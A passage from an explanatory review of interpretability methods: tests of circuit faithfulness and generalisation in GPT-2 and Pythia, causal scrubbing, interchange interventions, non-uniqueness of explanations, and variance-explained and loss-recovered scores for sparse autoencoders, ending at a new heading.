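The published circuit does better than the model because of the ablation, reaching 129% of the model's logit difference on the second set and 259% on the third. According to the explanation, the heads that detect repetition receive their input from the second "John", so the test replaces what they would receive from other positions, including the repeated "Mary". The circuit then gets information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, so the researchers' choice of positions in effect identifies the right one. In the full model, several of these heads respond about equally to both names.

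Nainani and colleagues restored the connections from the repeated mentions of Mary, which added 10 edges to the original 110 for the second set and 20 for the third. The circuit's logit difference then fell to 77% and 79% of the model's. A new search on these prompts found the same 26 heads and no others. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of the heads, but the published edges had to change. The model also does better when Mary's name comes first in the passage, which the three-step rule does not predict.

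### Searching for the worst inputs

In 2023, Friedman and colleagues replaced the internal representations of small transformers with simpler approximations. Some of the simplified models closely matched the originals on familiar data but behaved differently on data that required the model to generalise. Later researchers looked for similar gaps in circuits, as Nainani and colleagues did with repeated names.

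Such gaps can also appear on ordinary prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings on prompts from the original tasks. They used resample ablation and sampled a million pairs, each with a task prompt and a second prompt to supply the replacement values. For each pair they measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. In the version of the test closest to the original studies, the two prompts in a pair match in details such as the place and the object:

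| KL divergence | IOI | Docstring | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.85 | 6.06 | 0.46 |
| Worst pair | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

The Greater-Than circuit has no serious failures, as its top answer is a permissible year even in the ten worst cases. The IOI circuit's output is usually close to the model's but is sometimes confidently wrong. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and then "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top answer is "Stephen", while the circuit's is "Jacob", more than six logits ahead of its next choice.

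Seven of the ten worst IOI prompts in this test involve a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight objects in the dataset. The paper speculates that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but it does not identify them. The ablation may also contribute. In three of the ten cases, the second prompt has the giver's name where the first has the recipient's, so the replacement values may have pushed the circuit towards the wrong answer.

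In the main version of the test, the place and object could differ between the two prompts, and the mean divergence for IOI rose from 0.59 to 5.15. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider this a fair test because the published explanation gives no role to places or objects. In eight of the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer was "them". This suggests that the circuit had lost the information that a name should come next, as well as which name. Someone who regards predicting that a name comes next as outside the task could reasonably discount these failures, but not those from the matched prompts.

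The paper also works out how many samples a researcher needs for a reliable upper estimate of a high percentile. Suppose the aim is a figure at least as high as the true p-th percentile, with p written as a fraction. The researcher draws n independent samples and takes a slightly higher percentile, p + ε, from the sample. The figure is high enough with probability

F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p),

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. For example, the 99.5th percentile of 1,049 samples is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. For the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.05 percentage points and 99.9% probability, the researcher needs 31,236 samples.

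These numbers are easy to reach for small models. But the estimate applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample, so testing an explanation on a dataset with eight objects doesn't show that it holds for a ninth. The estimate also doesn't bound the worst case, which would require a proof that covers every input in a range.

### Other models and training runs

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of one Pythia-1B model and ten Pythia-410M models with different random seeds. The models learned the task early. After 2,000 steps, less than 2% of training, the median 410M model chose the right verb in both sentences of a pair 96.9% of the time. Accuracy changed little after that, but the circuits kept changing.

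In Pythia-1B, two attention heads carried information about the subject to the verb's position early in training, but a different head did so at the end. An explanation that names particular heads can therefore go out of date during training without any obvious change in the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues also estimated the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that passed a 50% threshold on two ablation tests, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. The set had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Of the 21 neurons, 18 were still in the set at the end.

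Yao and colleagues found the final Pythia-1B circuit on phrases like "The key to the cabinet" and reduced it to 18 neurons and one head. The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses and on natural text from Wikipedia. An explanation can therefore generalise well across wordings even if it generalises poorly across stages of training.

A description of a circuit's algorithm may generalise further than a list of its components. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues traced circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models. According to Yao and colleagues, Tigges's team found that the algorithm stayed the same while the circuit's components and size could change. This evidence comes from simple tasks in one family of models, and a researcher would still have to find which parts of a new model carry out each step.

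### Whether a circuit has to work beyond its task

One could object that researchers define a circuit for one task, so its behaviour on other inputs is irrelevant. Nainani and colleagues accept that there is no prior reason to expect circuits to generalise. Wang and colleagues defend narrow studies by comparing them to biological research on model organisms, whose findings can matter well beyond one species.

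The objection is right about the subgraph. If someone claims only that 26 heads roughly reproduce GPT-2 small's average preference on 15 sentence templates under mean ablation, a failure on sentences with three people does not refute that claim. But the objection does not apply to the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found on matched prompts, because those prompts came from the original task.

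It also assumes that the task has clear limits. The term "indirect object identification" applies equally to sentences with two people and sentences with three, yet a circuit for two people can fail on three. The stated algorithm is more open to counterexamples than the subgraph. The rule "remove any name that occurs twice" is not limited to particular templates, so its failure on the passage about Mary's good day counts against it.

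How far an explanation needs to generalise depends on its use. Someone studying how a transformer could solve the IOI task may need an explanation that covers only the original templates. Someone building a monitor needs one that covers whatever the model will encounter, including inputs an attacker has chosen to defeat the monitor.

A researcher can answer much of the objection by stating in advance which prompts the explanation is meant to cover, such as "two names in either order, active or passive". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the four circuits from such prompts score between 0.86 and 1.10 on one another's test sets, which supports a claim about that range. They score between 0.59 and 0.67 on prompts with three people, so the claim should be limited to prompts with two.

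## Testing the stated algorithm, and whether only one fits

The algorithm in a circuit explanation can be wrong even if the subgraph is right. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first neuron outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 (OR), and the second outputs 1 if both are (AND). The network outputs 1 if the first neuron's output minus the second's is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

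One researcher describes these steps correctly. Another claims that the first neuron copies the first input, the second copies the second input, and the network then checks whether the copies differ. That algorithm would also compute XOR, but this network doesn't use it. Both accounts name the same two neurons and give the right answer on all four possible inputs, so ablating everything outside the circuit can't show which is right. To find out, a researcher has to test what the neurons' values represent.

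### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from an AI safety research group, describes one such test. It starts from a hypothesis about what certain components represent. If the first neuron represents only the first input, then its value on one input should be as good as its value on any other input with the same first digit. A researcher can swap one for the other, and the network should still give the right answer. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their values from any input at all. The method makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run:

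1. Draw a reference input at random.
2. For each component that feeds the output and has a meaning under the hypothesis, draw a new input on which that meaning has the same value as on the reference input.
3. Draw one more input at random, and use it for all the other components that feed the output.
4. Repeat the procedure for whatever feeds each meaningful component, with the input just drawn for that component as the new reference. Continue back to the network's own inputs.
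5. Run the network forward on the resulting values, and average its performance over many reference inputs.

For the reference input (0, 1), the XOR network should output 1. Under the false account, the first neuron copies a 0 and the second copies a 1. The researcher might therefore draw (0, 0) for the first neuron, which outputs 0 on that input, and (1, 1) for the second, which outputs 1. The network then computes 0 − 1 and wrongly outputs 0. Over all possible draws it is right 56% of the time, little better than guessing. Under the correct account, the researcher swaps the first neuron's values only between inputs with the same OR, and the second's only between inputs with the same AND, so neither neuron's output changes and the network is always right.

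Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The basic hypothesis was that three attention heads determine the answer. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, and the third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. Further claims specified how the heads compute this. With the details for the first two heads, the scrubbed model kept 88% of its performance, measured by loss recovered. With the details for the third head instead, it kept 84%, and with both sets, it kept 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. The test of the most specific one combined values from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

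The second trial tested the usual account of induction heads, which complete a sequence such as "A B … A" with "B". In this account, a first-layer head records at each position which token came before. The induction head then finds the token that followed an earlier "A" and copies it. The account identified the right heads but left out much of what they do, and it recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. The team raised the figure to 86% by letting the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, letting it use more of the first layer's output, and adding a special role for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token.

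It is hard to know how good 72% or 86% is, and a member of the team wrote a few months later that they were confused about how to interpret such numbers. Buck Shlegeris, who helped to develop the method, wrote in a later comment on Redwood Research's post that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. He suspected that few researchers had taken up causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

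A false hypothesis can also pass, because the method can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. On the IOI templates, for example, it would accept either "the repeated name" or "the subject of the last clause" as the meaning of a head's output. A vague hypothesis also passes easily. If a hypothesis treats the whole network as one component that computes the answer, there is hardly anything to swap.

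Swapping values separately can even make a network look better than it is. Suppose two components outside the hypothesis each add an error of +1 or −1 to the output, always with the same sign. Their total is +2 or −2, and the average squared error is 4. If the researcher draws the two errors from different inputs, they cancel half the time and the average falls to 2. Redwood Research lists this loss of correlation as one way a hypothesis can pass when it shouldn't. A hypothesis can also pass wrongly if it leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. To keep researchers from gaining by leaving things out, Redwood proposes letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis wherever this would change the score most.

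The method also requires other inputs that match exactly, and some combinations of properties occur only once in a dataset. It has no natural way to handle continuous quantities, because it doesn't treat two inputs with nearly equal values as equivalent.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes changes that should leave the answer alone. An interchange intervention can instead make a change that should alter the answer, and checks whether it alters it in the way the algorithm predicts. The researcher takes a base input b and a source input s. They run the algorithm on b, but set one of its intermediate variables, v, to the value it has on s. They then do the same in the network with V, the part that supposedly holds v, and compare the final answers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the two agree:

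IIA = (number of pairs with M(b, V ← V(s)) = A(b, v ← v(s))) / (number of pairs tested),

where M is the network and A is the algorithm.

Suppose the base input to the XOR network is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 0), and we swap in the first neuron's value from the source. Under the false account, this replaces a copied 0 with a copied 1. Both copies are now 1, so the output should be 0. But the neuron actually computes OR, which is 1 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs 1. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the false account's predictions are right for 9, an IIA of 56%. The correct account has an IIA of 100%.

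Geiger (2025) treats causal scrubbing, activation patching and several other methods as applications of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more detailed one. In a larger network, one variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search handles this by learning new coordinates for a layer's activations. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into ordinary activations, and runs the rest of the network.

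Researchers still have to propose the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone who tests the wrong hypotheses may miss real causal structure. A different problem arises when several hypotheses pass.

### The argument from non-uniqueness

The false account of the XOR network failed both tests. In trained networks, however, accounts that contradict each other can all get perfect scores. The argument that this undermines circuit explanations has four premises and a conclusion:

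1. A circuit explanation is a claim about what happens inside a particular network, including which parts it uses and what steps they carry out.
2. Two explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail conflict if they contain different steps, or place the same steps in different parts of the network. At most one of them is right.
3. Researchers choose between explanations by scores such as circuit error and IIA.
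4. Conflicting explanations can all get perfect scores on the same network.
5. A perfect score therefore doesn't establish that an explanation is right.

The evidence for the fourth premise comes from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, in which Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model for which the data determine a single set of parameters. They ask whether the usual criteria likewise determine a single explanation.

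They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. In one search, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, working forward from the inputs. A reading was consistent if each neuron's activations separated the cases where its gate gives 1 from the cases where it gives 0. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

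One neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if a researcher counts outputs of 1 and above as "on", but an AND gate if they count only 2 as "on". Each choice affects how they can read the next layer, so the number of possible readings multiplies.

The other search started from the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas that compute XOR from AND, OR and negation within a depth of three, and tested two candidate algorithms by hand on this network. They tried every mapping from the intermediate gates to groups of neurons and looked for those with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 that were also minimal, a condition that avoids counting a mapping again when a broader one covers it. Both algorithms had several such mappings, so by this standard the network runs two different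 algorithms, each in several places.

These conditions are very permissive. XOR has only four distinct inputs (the team added some noise to them), so an explanation has few chances to fail. The test for circuits is also lenient, because it checks only final answers and not completeness. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, since they had to predict the effects of interventions as well as the answers.

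The team then repeated the searches on many networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The count of circuit readings is a lower bound, because they examined only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

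By contrast, training a network on more tasks reduced the number of explanations. With three neurons per layer, the number fell significantly as the network learned up to four logic gates at once, but did not clearly change from four to six. A likely reason is that a network with several tasks has less spare capacity, so fewer of its parts can be made to fit an arbitrary explanation. Large language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may have far fewer valid explanations for each. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

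Their one larger example is a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. It has two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. The team cut it at the first of the three-neuron layers and found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final part. The full network has at least as many, because this only requires the first part to contain a valid circuit, and the whole first part trivially counts as one. The example shows that a large network can have many valid circuits, but those 3,209 could differ only in the last few neurons, so it doesn't show that they give very different explanations.

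### Many circuits, possibly one mechanism

One reply is to reject the second premise. Two circuits with different edges need not conflict, because they may be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. They may differ only in which inputs to an OR gate the search happened to keep.

In June 2026, Makou and colleagues tested this idea on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word and ten more random words, and then repeated the first five, so the target should come next. The team drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often they appear in the models' training text, and used a fifth, mixed set as a control. The task was the same in every band. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

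Differences between the circuits for rare and common words were small compared with the differences between repeated searches. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Circuits for rarer words were also bigger in the four larger models.

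The team next tested whether the edges found in only one condition did anything special for that condition. They started from a strict core, the edges that appeared in all five conditions, and added the edges unique to one condition. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the condition the edges came from. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The edges unique to one condition therefore helped with copying words of any frequency.

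The strict core reached between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. A looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, performed much better. In the four models above 70 million parameters, it closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits. We would expect this result if the searches had found overlapping samples of one mechanism with several interchangeable routes.

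Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions, replacing the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within the same band gave almost the same result. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team reports results for the layer where the swap worked best, which was a late one, such as layer 11 of 12 in the 160-million-parameter model. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so swapping it provides little evidence about how the model found it.

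A test that never finds specialised circuits would be worthless, so the team built a case where they should exist. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it had to recall an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall depended on MLPs. The same search and comparison then gave very different results from those for word frequency:

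| Comparison in the two-rule models | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on the second set of prompts, relative to the first | 99.9% | |
| Benefit of one rule's special edges to the other rule, relative to its own | | −6% |

The special edges for one rule did not help with the other, so the method can detect two mechanisms when they are clearly separate. The team acknowledges that it might still miss two mechanisms that compete in an ordinary pretrained model.

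They also note that the study covers only one family of models and one kind of variation in the input. It treats an edge as the same at every token position, so it could miss specialisation by position, or by features within a component. Edges from a condition did help that condition slightly more than others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared with zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little to measure. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement again found circuits that transferred well between bands, although rarer words no longer had consistently larger circuits.

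The study also does not settle why the circuits differ. Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations: the search is unstable, several small subgraphs are equally good, or the model has real duplicate pathways. Their results directly support the first two. Establishing the third would require ablating several of the circuits together and observing how the model responds.

### Comparing circuits at the right level of detail

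Comparing whole components instead of edge lists, which may be too detailed, can hide real differences. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, whereas edge-level scoring keeps only the edges the search selected. Scoring the strict core in these two ways produced the rise of up to 85 percentage points mentioned earlier. In the largest Pythia model, the core's accuracy was 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. The core left out most of the edges the task needs, but source-level scoring put enough of them back to make it look nearly complete.

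Comparing circuits by their components can also produce accidental agreement. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (July 2026) studied transformers that predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from a version whose training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The overlap was much higher when they compared the ten top-scoring attention heads than when they compared groups of connections, where it was low and sometimes close to chance.

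But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the top ten. Such a rule can choose the same heads in both models because it breaks ties the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, the overlap in heads fell sharply. Someone who reported only the first comparison of heads could have concluded that the two models share a circuit.

The claim about shared heads depended on a tie-break, but an intervention supported another claim, that some components matter mainly for compound proofs. Simple proofs need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while compound proofs combine rules. Some components appeared in the circuits for compound proofs but not in those for the corresponding simple ones. Ablating these components in the sparse model lowered accuracy on compound proofs and left accuracy on simple proofs largely intact. Sheng and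 Fu recommend that researchers always report which kind of circuit they extracted and how they compared it with others.

The reply that there is one mechanism therefore works well for Makou's copying circuits, where transfer tests support it. It might also apply to many of the 85 XOR circuits. It doesn't help as much with the readings and mappings, because OR and AND are different steps. Treating them as one step described in too much detail would mean giving up on saying what the algorithm is.

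### How flexible the mapping may be

Another reply is to accept that the current criteria let in too many explanations and to make them stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing more fully on causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states. A researcher who leaves a component out of the explanation has to show by intervention that it can be left out. They also suggest using several different tests instead of a single score. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their networks.

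Such tests should eliminate circuits that could do the task but that the network doesn't depend on. But an explanation also includes a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, and a flexible enough mapping can make almost any algorithm fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for interchange interventions with values taken from real inputs. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task has a perfect mapping to any network that meets these conditions:

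- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the mapping can identify each input from its activations and look up the values the algorithm's variables would have on that input. After a swap, it can convert the new combination of values into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The mapping then carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only needs to produce different activations for different inputs.

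The XOR network with one OR neuron and one AND neuron doesn't meet the second condition, because both neurons have the same values on (0, 1) as on (1, 0). No mapping, however flexible, can recover the first input from them, so the false account stays false. But transformers rarely lose information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input distinct activations, if one ignores rounding.

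A perfect mapping might exist without anyone being able to find it, so they also trained mappings of different complexity. One experiment used the IOI task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver is named second. If the researcher swaps in the value from a sentence where the giver is named first, the algorithm's answer changes from "Juana" to "Kristi", and the network's answer should change too.

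With a non-linear mapping, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. It also fitted, though less well, trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. Accuracy was measured on held-out examples, so the mappings had not just memorised their training pairs. With the most complex mapping, the algorithm fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A high IIA with that mapping is therefore no evidence that the model has learned the algorithm.

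Linear mappings, by contrast, came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy over training rose roughly in line with the model's own. In this case, restricting the mappings to linear ones made IIA informative.

The restriction also mattered in another experiment. A small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With linear mappings, the intermediate results (whether each pair matched) were easy to find in the first layers and much harder to find in the third. With non-linear mappings, they could be found almost perfectly in every layer, so a researcher would draw different conclusions about where the network keeps them. Non-linear mappings also exceeded 80% on an untrained network. One algorithm, which just copies the first vector, stayed near 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues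 think their non-linear mapping was too small for it, so in practice even a flexible mapping doesn't fit every algorithm.

One solution is to allow only linear mappings, but such a test could reject a correct explanation, because there is good evidence that networks sometimes store information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow. Researchers faced the same question about probes, small classifiers that they train to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network.

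A stricter test would also require agreement under interventions with arbitrary values, which the theorem doesn't cover. But this test is hard to carry out, and it would judge explanations partly by how the network behaves in states it never reaches. A more modest safeguard is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the copy just as well, the fit is due to the mapping rather than to anything the network learned.

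### Whether there has to be one explanation

A final reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only valid one. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form. The two forms start from different quantities but make the same predictions, and nobody has to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues also point to a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics argued that the method can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Its defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model.

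This position is reasonable if the explanations agree on everything they will be used for. The two forms of mechanics agree in every experiment, but two circuits with perfect scores are known to agree only on the inputs and interventions tested. In the earlier OR example, a circuit with only one of the two chains predicts every answer but wrongly implies that disabling that chain would stop the behaviour.

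Some uses of an explanation also depend on which steps the model takes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model reached a harmless answer by dangerous reasoning, and two explanations with equal scores differ on what the reasoning was. Predicting the answer doesn't show which explanation is right, so the researcher needs an intervention for which the two explanations imply different results.

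## Share explained: variance, loss and analogues of R-squared

Few explanations of real models fit perfectly, so researchers often measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Statisticians have a standard measure of this kind, R-squared, the share of the variation in a quantity that a statistical model predicts. Interpretability researchers have built several scores on the same pattern, such as variance explained, loss recovered and replacement score.

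### What R-squared requires

Suppose three people weigh 60, 70 and 80 kilograms, and a statistician who knows only their heights predicts 62, 70 and 78. Someone who knew nothing about the individuals could do no better than guess the average, 70, each time. R-squared compares the squared errors of the two sets of guesses:

R² = 1 − Σ(yₙ − ŷₙ)² / Σ(yₙ − ȳ)² = 1 − 8/200 = 96%,

where yₙ is a true weight, ŷₙ its prediction and ȳ the average weight. Statisticians call the remaining 4% the fraction of variance unexplained. R² is 0 for predictions that do no better than the average, and negative for predictions that do worse.

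To calculate a similar share for a neural network, a researcher must choose a quantity to explain, a baseline and a distribution of inputs. The quantity might be a layer's activations, a logit difference or the model's loss. The baseline is the result that an explanation with no information would achieve. In regression, the obvious baseline is the average, which is the best constant guess under squared error. Networks have several candidates, including the various kinds of ablation. The normalised faithfulness ratio, for example, uses the empty circuit.

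The input distribution matters because the share explained depends on how much the inputs vary. Suppose y equals 2x plus random noise with a variance of 1. When x has a variance of 1, the rule y = 2x explains 80% of the variance in y (4 out of 5). When x has a variance of 0.25, the same rule explains only 50% (1 out of 2), although its errors are the same size.

### Variance explained in sparse autoencoders

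Variance explained is a natural score for a sparse autoencoder, because it measures how closely the approximation x̂ matches each activation vector x. But Heimersheim pointed out that researchers use conflicting formulas under that name. One adds up the errors and the deviations over all N activations before dividing:

1 − Σ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σ‖xₙ − μ‖².

Here μ is the average activation, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a vector's squared coordinates. Another formula divides first, for each activation separately, and then averages:

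1 − (1/N) Σ (‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖²).

Suppose two activations have squared deviations from the average of 100 and 1, and the autoencoder leaves squared errors of 10 and 0.5. The first formula, which directly extends R-squared, gives 1 − 10.5/101, or about 90%. The second averages the unexplained shares, 10% and 50%, and subtracts the result from 100%, which gives 70%. Like a faithfulness score that averages each prompt's ratio, the second formula is sensitive to small denominators, which here come from activations near the average. Heimersheim could not find a natural quantity that it measures, but he found it in the code for *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. A third formula calculates the explained share separately for each coordinate and averages the results.

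The confusion had already affected one of Heimersheim's own experiments, which tested whether explaining a high share of the variance shows that activations are sums of a few features. For comparison, he sorted the activations of Pythia-70M into thousands of clusters and replaced each activation with its cluster's average. At first this seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only autoencoders with more than 100 active features per token could match. But he had compared figures from different formulas. With the same formula for both, clustering explained 72% to 87%, about as much as basic autoencoders and less than the better ones, which often exceed 90%.

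Heimersheim considers the corrected result neutral about sparse autoencoders. It does show that explaining 80% of the variance is weak evidence that activations are sums of features, since clustering can explain a similar share while giving each activation only one label. He also found that the two formulas gave roughly proportional values within a layer, so either can be used to compare autoencoders there, but the ratio differed between layers.

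Some researchers don't subtract the mean activation when they normalise the error. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, divide the mean squared error by the mean of ‖x‖². If an activation is 9 on one input and 11 on another, and the reconstruction is always 10, R-squared is 0 because the reconstruction captures none of the variation. But this formula gives an error of 1/101, which looks like 99% explained.

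Der and colleagues' results also show how much a score can depend on the inputs. They trained one autoencoder on the activations of single tokens and another on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, then tested both on both kinds of input. An autoencoder that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.

| Trained on | Error on single tokens | Error on averages over a turn |
|---|---|---|
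| Single tokens | 0.162 | 0.355 |
| Averages over a turn | 1.799 | 0.097 |

Even with an agreed formula, one part of the activations can dominate the total. Some models produce a few enormous activation values, which can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduced this direction perfectly, but only two-thirds of the remaining variance, would explain 99.97% of the total variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) report a real case in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, where an autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

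The features that made up this direction also changed from one training run to the next. Of the 50 features ranked most important, an average of 47 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With the same number of active features, the new autoencoders also did up to 44% less damage to the model's performance.

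### Loss recovered

To find out whether a reconstruction preserves what the model needs, researchers insert it in place of the original activations and measure the loss. A language model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Loss recovered is the share

(L₀ − L*) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal loss, L* is its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L₀ is a baseline loss.

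Suppose the reconstruction raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.1 nats. It recovers 9.9 of 10 nats (99%) against a baseline loss of 13, but 3.9 of 4 (97.5%) against a baseline of 7. The damage is the same in both cases, with the model typically giving the right token about 10% less probability, but the unexplained share is two and a half times as large with the lower baseline.

The usual baseline for autoencoders is zero ablation, which sets the residual stream to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues that this does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction can get a high score. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* recommends mean ablation instead and reports the share of the loss that the autoencoder fails to recover. Other researchers set all the autoencoder's features to zero, which usually has a similar effect to mean ablation because the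 autoencoder still outputs its constant term.

For causal scrubbing, Redwood Research shuffled the right answers among the inputs and used the model's loss on the shuffled answers as the baseline. This loss can be much higher than that of a blind guess. Suppose two labels are equally common and a classifier gives the right one a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01 nats. With shuffled labels, it is confidently wrong half the time and its loss is 2.31. A guess of 50% for each label on every input has a loss of 0.69, so it recovers 70% of the loss while ignoring the input.

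Redwood's team chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why a model makes its particular guesses. With this baseline, a hypothesis that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs scores 0. They also warned that the percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses. Their figures of 72% to 88% for the bracket classifier used this baseline and would have been lower against a blind guess.

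*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposed expressing the loss with an autoencoder inserted as the amount of computation needed to train a language model to the same loss, which requires no ablation. Inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. This measure makes the damage easier to judge than a percentage close to 100 does, but it requires a reliable curve relating loss to training computation, which outside researchers may not have.

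The compute measure did not replace loss recovered. SAEBench uses loss recovered with zero ablation, and so does *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026). In that paper, autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens had loss scores close to those of autoencoders trained on 500 million. But scores for individual features often rose and fell irregularly as the data increased, so a loss score near its ceiling was a poor guide to them.

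Karvonen and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they scored more than 200 autoencoders on eight metrics. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries of general features inside larger ones. With fewer than 100 active features per token, they ranked fifth of seven types on loss recovered at a given sparsity, but did best on five of the eight metrics, mostly tests of whether single features match recognisable concepts and keep different concepts apart. Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered for all seven types but made most of them worse at separating concepts.

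Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction with few active features is necessary but not sufficient. In theory, a dictionary of unlimited size could have a separate feature for every activation and so reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature. Such a dictionary would list the activations without explaining them.

### Replacement and completeness scores

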